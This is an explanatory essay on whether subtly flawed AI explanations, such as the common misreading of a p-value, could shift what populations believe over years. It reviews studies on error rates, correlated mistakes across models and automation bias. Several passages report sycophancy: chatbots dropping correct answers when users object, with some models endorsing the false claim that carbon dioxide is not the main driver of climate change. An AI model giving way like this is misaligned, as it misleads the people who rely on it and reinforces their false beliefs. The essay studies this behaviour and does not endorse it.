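# Whether flawed AI explanations could shift what people believe over the long run

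## The worry, its terms and the argument behind it

People now ask AI systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini for explanations as well as facts, for example what a diagnosis implies or why a program crashes. Some of these explanations contain errors that readers do not notice. If many people accept the same error and keep believing it, a larger share of a population or a profession might come to believe something false over the years. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) set out one of the fuller versions of this worry in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*. They call authoritative-sounding text that lacks due care for truth "careless speech". They see the main risk in small errors that can convince even experts, and they expect the damage to shared knowledge to build up slowly. Whether this damage happens at all is an empirical question, and their paper is a work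 of law and philosophy. They wrote that a full accounting of the damage was impossible so early in the technology's use.

### A p-value of 0.03

Suppose a student reads that a drug trial produced a p-value of 0.03 and asks a chatbot what that means. The reply is clear and well organised, but it includes the false statement that "there is a 3% chance that the result is due to chance".

*The ASA Statement on p-Values*, written by Wasserstein and Lazar and published by the American Statistical Association (ASA) in 2016, correctly defines a p-value as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. In the drug trial, the model includes the assumption that the drug makes no difference. So 0.03 means that if the drug did nothing and the analysts' other assumptions were true, about 3 trials in 100 would give a result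 at least this strong. In symbols, the p-value is P(a result at least this extreme | chance alone), where the bar means "given". The chatbot's sentence instead describes P(chance alone | this result).

A result's p-value can be very different from the probability that the result is due to chance. In the Retraction Watch interview *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016), Ron Wasserstein of the ASA imagined testing a new treatment against the current one on five matched pairs of patients. If the treatments are equally good, the new one has a one-in-two chance of doing better in any pair, so the probability that it does better in all five, which is the p-value for that result, is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03. Suppose researchers ran the same trial on 1,000 new treatments, of which 900 were no better than the old one and 100 were good enough to do better in any pair nine times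 in ten. About 28 of the 900 would win all five pairs by chance (900 × 1/32), as would about 59 of the 100 good treatments (100 × 0.9⁵). About a third of these 87 results would be due to chance, although each has a p-value of 0.03. That share would be 5% if half of the 1,000 treatments were good, and 100% if none were.

The p-value has no information about how many treatments work, so it cannot give the number the student wanted. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) call the common reading of it, as the probability that chance alone operated, "completely backwards". Analysts compute a p-value by assuming that chance operated alone, so it cannot also be the probability of that assumption.

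The wrong definition of a p-value reads better than the correct one. It is short, uses the right vocabulary and answers a question people have. Wasserstein and Lazar note that researchers often want to turn a p-value into the probability that chance produced their data. Few people would think to ask the question that the correct definition answers. Greenland and colleagues hold that no interpretation of these statistics is at once simple, intuitive, correct and foolproof, so anyone who tries hard to be simple and intuitive is likely to give up some correctness. The error is also hard to notice later, because a student who believes it will still treat 0.03 as significant and 0.30 as not, just as a statistics lecturer might.

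### The terms

An *AI explanation* is text an AI system produces about why or how something is so, beyond the answer itself. For example, the sentence about a 3% chance is part of an explanation, whereas "The p-value is 0.03" is an answer.

A *subtle flaw* is an error in an explanation that a typical reader would not notice without checking another source. Whether an error is subtle depends on who is reading. A statistician would notice the error in the 3% sentence at once, but a student might not. Wachter and colleagues define careless speech more broadly and include missing references, one-sided sourcing and a lack of any signal of uncertainty.

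A *misconception* is a stable false belief about how something works that leads to predictable wrong answers. Three students are asked how probable it is that the drug in the trial does nothing. The first answers 3% because the p-value is 0.03, and would answer 8% if it were 0.08, so she has a misconception. The second has no idea, which is ignorance. The third misreads 0.03 as 0.3 but corrects himself a moment later, which is a slip.

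*Drift of understanding* is a lasting change, over years, in the share of a group that holds a given misconception. If 40% of one year's psychology graduates held the 3% reading and 55% of graduates ten years later did, that would be drift, provided the change lasted. One student's error or one bad year is not drift. A lasting fall in the share also counts as drift, though the worry is about a rise.

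### What drift is easily confused with

Deliberate misinformation comes from someone who wants to deceive people. Suppose a supplement maker fills the web with pages that present p = 0.03 as "97% proven", developers train AI systems on those pages, and a chatbot repeats the claim to a student. The company intended the deception, even though nobody in the conversation did. A lasting rise in the number of people who believe the claim would still be drift, since the term covers any such change regardless of motive. But it would be poor evidence for the worry about unintended flaws, and the obvious remedy would be to act against the company.

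People can lose a skill without acquiring a false belief. An analyst who has let AI run her statistical tests for five years may no longer be able to run one herself. The two problems are harder to tell apart when a colleague asks her what a p-value is and she, having forgotten, improvises the 3% reading because it sounds right. One answer cannot show whether she holds a misconception or guessed. Asking her several differently worded questions over a few weeks probably can, because her wrong answers will stay the same if she holds a misconception and vary if she is guessing.

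Some students hand their exercises to a chatbot and learn nothing. Suppose the share of correct answers to a p-value question, on an exam taken without AI, falls from 60% to 45% over a decade. If the lost 15 points scatter across all the wrong options, students have learned less, but if nearly all of them go to the 3% reading, a misconception has spread. Researchers can't tell these cases apart from a pass rate alone, but they can with a concept inventory, a standard multiple-choice test whose wrong options each match a known misconception.

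Loss of variety in ideas is also different from drift. If every student gave the ASA's definition of a p-value in the same words, their understanding would be uniform but correct. The distinction is harder to draw if a generation learns from AI explanations that cover p-values but never mention Bayesian methods, which do assign probabilities to hypotheses. A graduate who has never encountered those methods has a narrower education, but one who believes that no method can assign such probabilities has a misconception. It would be drift if a growing share of graduates held that misconception.

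AI models can also get worse when developers train them on text that other AI models wrote, but this degradation is separate from drift in what readers believe. If a degraded chatbot produced the 3% reading more often but all its readers knew better, there would be no drift. Drift could also occur with a chatbot that never changed. The two are harder to separate in a feedback loop, where people learn the reading from AI and repeat it in their own papers, and developers then train the next models on those papers. Formal models of "knowledge collapse" describe loops of roughly this kind. Researchers studying such a loop would have to measure the AI models' errors and the readers' beliefs separately, because each could be causing the other.

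### Five premises

The worry assumes that AI systems have a large audience, and they do. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about four in ten use chatbots to search for information and six in ten read the AI summaries above search results. Stephenson and Armstrong's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* covers explanations rather than just searches. In its poll of 1,054 UK undergraduates, 61% had used AI to explain concepts while preparing assessed work, compared with 58% the year before, a difference no larger than the poll's margin of error. Google says its AI Mode search has over a billion monthly users.

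The argument from there to a rise in false belief has five premises.

1. AI explanations contain subtle flaws, which many users receive in the same form.
2. Readers mostly do not notice these flaws.
3. Readers keep the error when the AI is gone.
4. People and institutions correct such errors slowly.
5. People therefore acquire the misconception faster than others lose it, and the share of holders rises.

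Supporting premise 1 requires experts to grade explanations as well as final answers. It also requires a count of *correlated errors*, meaning errors that different AI systems make on the same questions and in the same direction. *Beyond Accuracy* (McGee, Smith and Cabrera, 2026) shows how much more work an ordinary evaluation would need to provide that evidence. The study put 90 questions from four statistics exams to 15 AI models, which got between 55% and 78% of the 73 multiple-choice questions right. Those scores probably exaggerate the models' misunderstandings, because 24 of the questions depended on an image, a few required results from an earlier question that the models had not seen, and a reply that reached no conclusion counted as wrong. Explanations from different companies' models drew on much the same concepts, but explanations of the same question will do so whether or not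 they share mistakes. McGee and colleagues also write that models frequently produced plausible explanations with subtle conceptual inaccuracies, as premise 1 asserts, but they give no count of them.

To test premise 2, an experimenter would give ordinary readers a flawed explanation without warning them and record how many object. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) studied something similar in *Plausibility as Failure*. Their evaluators, who were asked to judge AI answers, relied more on surface cues as the material grew denser and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. People who aren't asked to judge answers presumably catch fewer errors, although they may know their own subject better than an evaluator does.

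Premise 3 concerns *carry-over*, in which a person repeats an AI system's error after the system is no longer there. The evidence has to come from a test that people take without access to AI, preferably weeks later and alongside a group that learned the same thing elsewhere. A change of mind just after an answer is weaker evidence. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that detailed and confident AI answers changed people's beliefs, more so when they were checking facts than when they were weighing opinions, but that high confidence did not lead people to reverse their stance completely. Someone who asks a chatbot about p-values with no prior view has no stance to reverse and may be easier to influence.

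Testing premise 4, that correction is slow, requires a long record of when experts identified an error and how many people still held it afterwards. Misreadings of the p-value have such a record. Wasserstein and Lazar wrote that nothing in the 2016 statement was new and that statisticians had been warning about these problems for decades, to little avail. Surveys have found p-value errors even among teachers. Their account of the statement's origins begins with the statistician George Cobb, who complained that colleges teach the 0.05 threshold because journals use it, and researchers use it because colleges taught it to them. Still, the p-value may be an unusually favourable case for the worry, because people who misread it seldom encounter evidence of their mistake. A nurse who is wrong about a dose will sooner or later see evidence of the error in the patient's condition, which is an *external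 anchor*, a check that depends on neither AI output nor common opinion.

Premise 5 is really the conclusion, and it depends on two rates. The *acquisition rate* is the yearly share of non-holders who pick up a misconception, and the *correction rate* is the yearly share of holders who lose it. The number of holders grows only if more people pick up the misconception in a year than lose it. The first four premises could all be true and the share of people who hold the misconception could still fall, because AI also corrects people. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) finds that personalised dialogues with AI substantially reduce belief in conspiracy theories, apparently mainly by supplying relevant counterevidence. A chatbot that sometimes teaches the 3% reading might talk more people out of it than into it. To find out, researchers would have to ask comparable samples the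 same questions over many years and record where the respondents had learned the subject.

### Compared with what

Students were already getting flawed explanations of p-values before chatbots. *Tutorials in population neuroimaging*, a published guide to research methods, defines the p-value as the probability that an observed association is due to chance, assuming that the null hypothesis (no real association) is true and that the study has no biases. This definition is wrong because, under those assumptions, chance is the only explanation left, so the probability that it produced the result is 100%. Greenland and colleagues write that misreadings of this sort dominate much of the scientific literature. A student who got the 3% sentence from a chatbot might well have got it from a lecturer.

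AI explanations therefore have to be compared with the textbooks, teachers and websites they replace. Suppose that 30 in 100 students who learn from a course's usual materials come away with the 3% reading, against 20 in 100 who learn from a chatbot. A study of the chatbot alone would correctly show that it misleads one student in five. Replacing the usual materials with the chatbot would still lower the share of students with that reading. Each step of the argument needs the same comparison, because readers also miss errors in print and remember them.

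It matters whether sources make the same mistakes, as well as how often each is wrong. A student who gets the same wrong answer from three chatbots has no disagreement to prompt a check, as there would be between two conflicting textbooks. But a developer can correct a model for all its users at once, while old copies of a textbook keep their errors. The p-value example offers little support for the older sources, since so many of them shared the mistake.

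One objection to judging AI against human error is that people hedge, whereas AI responses, as Wachter and colleagues point out, rarely contain signals of confidence or doubt. Listeners may use such signals to decide how much to believe. But textbooks seldom express doubt either. If confident wording does make people more likely to keep believing AI errors, researchers will detect the effect as long as they compare what people believe afterwards and do not just count the errors in each source.

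Some people who ask a chatbot what a p-value is would otherwise have asked nobody and stayed ignorant. If the chatbot explains p-values correctly nine times in ten, most of these people learn something true, and a few pick up a misconception they would never have had. The share of this group who understand p-values and the share who misunderstand them can therefore both rise.

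## What errors AI explanations contain, and whether AI systems share them

Premise 1 is that AI explanations contain subtle flaws and that many users receive the same ones. Whether the flaws are the same matters as much as how many there are. Suppose a million students ask chatbots to explain a concept, and 5% of them receive and believe a flawed explanation. If the flawed explanations are spread evenly across 50 different errors, each error gains 1,000 believers, too few for most surveys to detect. If they all contain the same error, that error gains 50,000 believers.

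### Kinds of subtle flaw

An explanation can give a wrong reason for a right answer. For example, a chatbot might correctly tell a student that a drug trial's result is significant at the 5% level, but wrongly explain that this is because there is only a 3% chance that the drug does nothing. The student's homework gets full marks, so nothing prompts her to check the reasoning.

Other explanations leave out a condition. Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely two numerical variables follow a straight line. Spearman's coefficient uses only the order of the values, so it also suits ordered categories such as school grades. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) audited AI feedback on a statistics exam and found six comments that treated the two coefficients alike and left out Spearman's use for ordered categories. A student who reads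 such a comment will not know which coefficient to choose for grades, though they learn nothing false about numerical data.

A chatbot may also state a finding too broadly. For example, if a drug eased joint pain in a trial of 200 women over 60 during six weeks of treatment, the chatbot may write that "the drug eases joint pain." That sentence omits who was studied and for how long, and a reader cannot tell from it that anything is missing.

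Some AI explanations are outdated. Until May 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris, and many older textbooks and web pages give that definition. The definition is now based on a fixed value of the Planck constant, a number from quantum physics. A model that learned mainly from older pages may repeat the old definition, and a reader who looks it up may well find a page that gives the same one.

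Finally, a chatbot can give a correct explanation and then abandon it when the user objects. For example, it may tell a student that a p-value of 0.03 is not the probability that chance produced the result, then agree that it is when she says her lecturer told her so. Researchers call this tendency to side with the user *sycophancy*. It probably lowers the correction rate more than it raises the acquisition rate, because a person who objects to a correct explanation often already holds the false belief, and the chatbot confirms it instead of correcting it.

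### How often explanations are wrong

McGee and colleagues reported subtle inaccuracies in AI explanations but did not count them. Herklotz and colleagues counted how often errors appeared in feedback that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote for 70 students on an introductory statistics course in Munich. The students took an online mock exam of 38 exercises in January 2024, and GPT-4 received the lecturers' correct solution along with each answer. An author who grades the real exam read all 2,389 pieces of feedback, and a colleague checked the flagged ones. They found at least one error in 167 pieces, or 7% of the total.

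Errors were more common in the feedback to students who most needed an explanation. About 11% of the feedback on wrong answers contained an error, compared with under 3% of the feedback on right answers. But the course had about 300 students and could not offer them individual feedback from a person, so most of them would otherwise have received no individual feedback.

Seven per cent is too high a figure for premise 1, which concerns only errors that readers do not notice. Herklotz and colleagues counted anything that might confuse a first-semester student as an error, and they separate errors that students can spot fairly easily from convincing explanations that "silently" introduce a wrong concept. In ten cases, for example, the feedback rejected a student's correct answer of 0.3021 euros because the model solution gave 30 cents. Most students would see what had happened. The errors were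 harder to spot in fourteen comments on the chi-squared statistic, a measure of association between two categorical variables. These comments showed one valid formula but explained the steps of a different one. Eight more comments confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal variables, whose categories have none.

Together with the six comments on Spearman's coefficient, these make 28 silent errors, or a little over 1% of all the feedback. Another 30 comments treated a yes-or-no variable (whether a household has children) as the number of children. A student might see that as a misreading of the exercise or might come away with a wrong idea of how regression works. Including these comments raises the share to 2.4%. Both figures are rough because they count only the errors that the paper describes individually, but they suggest a rate closer to 1% or 2% than to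 7%. A chatbot in everyday use has no lecturer's solution to work from, which would raise the rate.

Newer AI models answer far more exam-style questions correctly than GPT-4 did. Repeating the Munich audit with a current model would show how much their explanations have also improved.

Progress may be uneven, because a model can get better at answering questions without getting better at keeping the limits of a finding. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals to see whether the summaries claimed more than the studies supported. Most of the ten models overgeneralised even when asked to be accurate. Three of them, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. This may be because a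 summary without its qualifications is shorter and clearer, and few tests penalise omissions. Developers have since replaced most of the models in the study, so its percentages are not a guide to present rates.

The newest figures come from *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report that UNESCO and University College London presented in November 2026 at the COP31 climate conference. The researchers tested up to 33 leading models and found few errors on established facts, but many more on questions that called for judgement. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the best models correctly answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions, but only 71% to 77% of questions about whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim.

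Models did worst on questions about pairs of climate policies. If a carbon tax and a wind power subsidy would each close the same coal plants, for instance, the two together save less carbon than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers asked whether various pairs would achieve more than, less than or the same as that sum. They checked the answers to 656 policy questions against En-ROADS, a climate policy simulator, as Kitson describes in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026). The models averaged 33.8%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They did relatively well on the effects of single policies, Das reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (2026), so they seem to have known what each policy does but failed to work out the combined effect.

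Models can score at chance level without guessing. If every model assumed that the effects of two policies simply add up, and that was true of a third of the pairs, each would score 33% and all would make identical mistakes on the rest. These shared mistakes would raise the risk of long-run drift in beliefs much more than guessing would, because readers everywhere would learn the same false rule.

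Most of these tests grade answers rather than explanations, and the results for explanations are better. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that climate scientists judged that models could write open-ended explanations comparable to PhD-level work. This is evidence against premise 1 where a reader asks about established climate science in a major language. Readers of other languages get more errors. Across the five models that the researchers tested in 13 languages, average accuracy was 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili, so nearly twice as many answers were wrong in Swahili.

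The researchers also tested sycophancy. They took questions that 15 models had answered correctly and challenged the answers, first with plain disagreement, then with claims of expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model changed some of its answers, and Heath reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Some models endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Global Issues reports that about eight in ten of the changed answers changed at the first sign of disagreement. But the researchers challenged correct answers deliberately. The harm sycophancy does outside the laboratory depends on how often ordinary readers do the same, and people who ask about an unfamiliar subject may seldom do so.

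### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A student who doubts a chatbot's explanation can ask another company's chatbot, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do so, using several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, the study measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

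| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option, by chance | Same wrong option, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

HELM questions have four options, so two models that choose at random among the three wrong ones will match a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which makes a chance match rarer.

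The 60% figure applies only when both models are wrong, and the second chatbot may well be right when the first is wrong. Suppose it correctly answers half of the questions that the first gets wrong. Out of 100 such questions, a student who checks the first chatbot against the second will get the correct answer from the second 50 times, a different wrong answer 20 times and the same wrong answer 30 times. She sees a disagreement in 70 cases, so the check is still worth making. If the models' wrong answers matched only by chance, she would see the same wrong answer about 17 times instead of 30.

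When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same option more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer have no publicly stated connection, yet they chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also matched more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for the other factors.

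This is evidence against the hope that better models would make only scattered errors. Part of this may have a harmless explanation, though. As models improve, they stop making easy mistakes, and the questions they still get wrong are likely to be those with an especially tempting wrong option. Some answer keys also contain mistakes, and on those questions good models will all choose the correct answer and be marked wrong.

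*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* by Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) challenges the way researchers measure such agreement. (Nikhil Garg worked on both papers.) Researchers call it "monoculture" when AI models agree too much. Jo and colleagues point out that "too much" requires a baseline, which the analyst has to choose.

Two unrelated models can fail on more of the same questions when some questions are harder than others. Suppose each model answers 80% of questions correctly. If all the questions are equally hard, both models fail on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them. If instead both models always succeed on half of the questions and each succeeds 60% of the time on the other half, each still scores 80%, but both fail on 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 8% of the questions.

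Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had failed, which guards against this particular problem. But some wrong options are more tempting than others, and two unrelated models may fall for the same one. Jo and colleagues therefore gave each option of each question its own difficulty. They used item response theory, a method that exam designers developed, in which the probability that a model judges an option correctly is

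σ(aθ + d).

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the option is to judge, a is how sharply the option separates able models from weaker ones, and σ is a curve that converts any number into a probability. Jo and colleagues then looked for agreement beyond what the formula predicted. In the HELM data, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. In the Hugging Face data, some of the excess remained, and the models formed clusters that matched their developers and families better than their strengths in particular subjects.

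Jo and colleagues' method can also hide real agreement. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked almost uncorrelated, because the method attributed their shared errors to hard questions. The correlation reappeared once other companies' models were added. HELM may therefore appear to have no monoculture because its models are too similar for the method to detect it. The researchers say they cannot tell whether this is the reason or there really is none. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

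The baseline makes no difference to a student who gets the 3% reading of the p-value from two chatbots. Premise 1 depends on the raw rate of matching errors, and nobody disputes that this rate is high on these tests. The baseline does matter for choosing a remedy. A model built from different data by different methods should help if models match because of a common origin. If they match because the wrong answer is an easy mistake to make, a new model will probably make it too, and so might a textbook author.

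### How many sources ten chatbots amount to

Statisticians have a formula for how much independent information a set of overlapping sources provides. The *effective number of independent sources* is

N / (1 + (N − 1)r),

where N is the number of sources and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0, one source's errors give no hint of where another will fail, and N sources count as N. If r is 1, all the sources fail on exactly the same questions, and together they count as one.

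The formula for the effective number comes from the variance of an average. If N measurements are independent and each has variance v (a measure of spread), their average has variance v/N, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If every pair has correlation r, the variance of the average is v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N, which is larger when r is positive because shared errors do not cancel. The effective number is the number of independent measurements whose average would have that same variance.

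*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the error correlation, r, for four small open models. The paper is about AI agents that bet on events, but its questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. Each question had one right answer and one wrong one. Between separate runs of the same model, r averaged 0.68. Asking one such model ten times is therefore equivalent to asking about 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4 independent sources. More runs add little, because the effective number of sources cannot exceed 1/r, which is about 1.5 here.

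Asking different models worked better than repeating the question to one chatbot, with a correlation of 0.40 between models. At that level, ten models would count as 2.2 independent sources, and no number of models would count as more than 2.5.

These numbers probably overstate the overlap between explanations from today's leading systems. The models were small, and Begin and colleagues note that questions about misconceptions may inflate the correlation. Each question also offered only one wrong answer, so two models that missed the same question had to give the same wrong answer, whereas a written explanation can go wrong in many ways.

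Some of the similarity comes from training. In preference optimisation, developers train a model to favour the answers that raters preferred. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after this step. In a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the correlation between runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80, and in one with 70 billion it rose from 0.47 to 0.75. The training also raised accuracy, by 2 percentage points in the smaller model and 10 in the larger one, but it made the remaining errors more repeatable, so each one reaches more users in the same form.

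### Old mistakes or new ones

If AI models mostly repeat mistakes that people already make, they will seldom create new misconceptions, although they may help existing ones persist. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) compared models' errors with students'. They collected 3,202 four-option questions from educational tests in subjects from biology to the humanities, with records of which options students had chosen, and gave the questions to open models from the Qwen and LLaMA families.

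In one version of the experiment, the models saw all four options and picked a letter. When they were wrong, they chose the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for a random wrong choice. In another version, Liu and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of each option, without showing it the alternatives. The rate then fell to between 39% and 44%, still above chance. A chatbot that explains something in its own words usually has no list of options to compare, so the lower range may be the better guide.

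Larger models made far fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were at least as similar to the students'. When given the answer options, the smallest Qwen model got 1,781 questions wrong, and in 52% of those it chose the students' most common wrong answer. The largest got 435 wrong and chose the students' most common wrong answer in 59% of them.

An experiment of this design cannot detect invented errors, because the tests supplied all the wrong answers. The Munich audit could have, because GPT-4 wrote its feedback freely. Herklotz and colleagues found fewer than five outright inventions, such as birds and fish in a comment about a table of cat and dog owners, and students could easily see that these were wrong. The silent errors were more ordinary ones that a beginner could also make, such as confusing ordinal with nominal variables. Neither study is large or recent enough to settle the matter,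 but both are consistent with the p-value example, in which a chatbot repeats a mistake already widespread in the scientific literature.

An old mistake adds to drift only if chatbots leave more people believing it than older sources would have. If chatbots invent an error, nobody believed it before, so any lasting spread would be drift. Invented errors would also be easier to trace to AI.

### Whether varied prompts scatter the errors

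Chatbot users each ask their own question in their own words, so they don't all get the same text, as readers of a textbook do. One could therefore expect the errors in the answers to differ from user to user, even when everyone uses the same model.

The Munich exam is a fair test of this because GPT-4 wrote separate feedback for every student. The wording varied considerably. Among students who answered the same question correctly, some got only a confirmation, while others also got an explanation of the concept. Yet the same error, drawing on the wrong table, appeared in 34 comments on one exercise, and the misreading of the variable about children appeared in 30 comments on another. More than four in ten of the 70 students received each error. Half of the exercises had only one to five flawed comments each, so many errors were not widely repeated, but these two accounted for 64 of the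 167 flawed comments. An exam makes answers more alike than ordinary use does, since everyone responds to the same question and GPT-4 received the same model solution each time.

Begin and colleagues used prompts to give ten copies of a model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. The correlation between the copies' errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44, which raised the effective number of independent sources from about 1.6 to 2. Varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, produced a similar correlation but lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points. Varying the prompts helps about as much as switching to different models, and most of the correlation remains.

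A change of prompt can also push errors further in one direction. *AI sees Climate Change as Hotter than Human Experts* (Tamang, 2025) tested AI models with statements from a 2023 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The models often overestimated the impacts of climate change compared with the scientists' consensus, and they did so more strongly when the researchers asked them to respond as a climate scientist. Users who add that instruction to get more expert answers may all get more exaggerated ones instead.

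If a model makes different mistakes in Swahili and in English, its Swahili and English users may not pick up the same misconceptions. But students on the same course or nurses in the same country mostly ask in the same language, so their beliefs can still drift together.

A sycophantic chatbot adapts its answer to what the user already believes, so its errors vary only as much as users' beliefs do. If a thousand students dispute a correct explanation of p-values, and most of them were taught the 3% reading, most of their objections will push the chatbot towards the same mistake.

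## Whether people notice a flawed explanation

Premise 2 is that readers mostly do not notice the flaws in AI explanations. By definition, a typical reader misses a subtle flaw unless she checks another source, so whether the premise holds depends on how often readers check and how many of the flaws they encounter are subtle to them. Few experiments have directly measured how often people notice flaws. In one that did, learners reported only about 15% of a chatbot's errors. Most researchers instead give people wrong advice with an explanation and record how many follow it.

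### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice instead of checking it or using one's own judgement. A doctor, for example, may prescribe the wrong drug because the software recommended it, or overlook a dangerous combination of drugs because the software did not flag it. Readers of explanations can make the same two kinds of mistake. One student believes the false sentence about a 3% chance, while another reads that "the drug eases joint pain" and never asks whether the trial included anyone like her. Nearly all the experiments test whether people act on wrong advice, so they provide little evidence about explanations that leave something out.

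According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, researchers who studied how people work with machines first described automation bias in aviation, and others later documented it with software that supports medical decisions. Unlike a cockpit warning light, a chatbot gives reasons, which could make its errors either easier or harder to catch.

### What an explanation adds to bare advice

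An explanation can help readers check an AI's answer, but it can also make them more inclined to believe it. Regulators have hoped that the first effect would be stronger. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an early test with 457 hospital clinicians that did not support this hope. The clinicians diagnosed patients from chest X-rays with help from AI models, some of which the researchers had deliberately biased. One tended to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and heatmaps that showed the model focusing on irrelevant features, such as low bone density, did not help them regain it. But heatmaps need interpreting, and reasons in plain words might be easier to check.

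Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested plain-language explanations in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*. They gave 257 medical students in Wuhan 15 cases each, for 3,855 decisions in total. Each case described a patient and listed five drugs, only one of which was right. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be right. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and divided the points again, knowing that accurate judgements earned more money. About half saw only the model's recommendation, and the others also saw its reasons. The researchers planted no errors in the advice. GPT-4o had answered all 817 questions in the question bank the cases came from, and 73.4% of its answers were right.

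The table shows the average share of points that students gave to the right drug after seeing the advice.

| | Recommendation only | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

The AI was right in about 73% of cases, so the net effect of explanations was

(0.73 × 6.3) − (0.27 × 4.9) ≈ 3.3 points in the students' favour.

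For an AI that is right with probability p, the gain and the loss cancel when 6.3p = 4.9(1 − p), which gives p = 4.9/11.2, or about 44%. Explanations from a more accurate AI would help on average if the two effects stayed the same size. These estimates are not very firm, since another version of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, which raises the break-even point to 52%. Today's leading models score well above both break-even points on most exam-style questions.

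AI explanations that improve learning on average can still cause drift, because drift concerns one misconception at a time. Suppose a chatbot explains 99 concepts correctly and gives everyone the same wrong explanation of the hundredth. The average exam mark will rise because students understand the 99 better, but more students will hold the misconception about the hundredth.

Much of the harm in the Wuhan study came from the recommendation itself. Among students who at first favoured the right drug and then received wrong advice, those who saw only the recommendation ended up giving the right drug 35.7% of their points, and those who also saw an explanation gave it 21.3%. Explanations also made students more certain, which left them less reason to look anything up. Khanna and colleagues measured certainty by adding up the squared shares of points on each drug, so the score is 1 if all the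 points are on one drug and 0.2 if they are spread evenly. After wrong advice, the average score was 0.84 without an explanation and 0.89 with one.

People with no medical training reacted similarly in a larger study, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes how 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, of which the AI classified ten correctly. Among participants who saw only the AI's prediction and confidence level, accuracy rose by 8.6 points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 when it was wrong. Others also read an explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 21.1 when it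 was wrong. The explanation therefore added 4.8 points to the benefit of correct advice and 6.5 to the harm of wrong advice, so it would help on average only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

Many of the wrong explanations in this study would have passed a quick check. Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4V rarely invented clinical signs, but tended to match ambiguous features to the textbook criteria for whichever diagnosis it had to explain. In one case the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation included the line "the shape of one half does not match the other half". A reader could look at the photograph, see that this was roughly true, and trust the diagnosis more.

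Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested 111 novice medical students. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam with reliable AI help, with authoritative but flawed help, or with none. Misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement. The students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. With 111 students in three groups, though, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It also compared explanations only with no AI help, so it cannot separate the harm caused by the reasons from the harm caused by the answer they supported.

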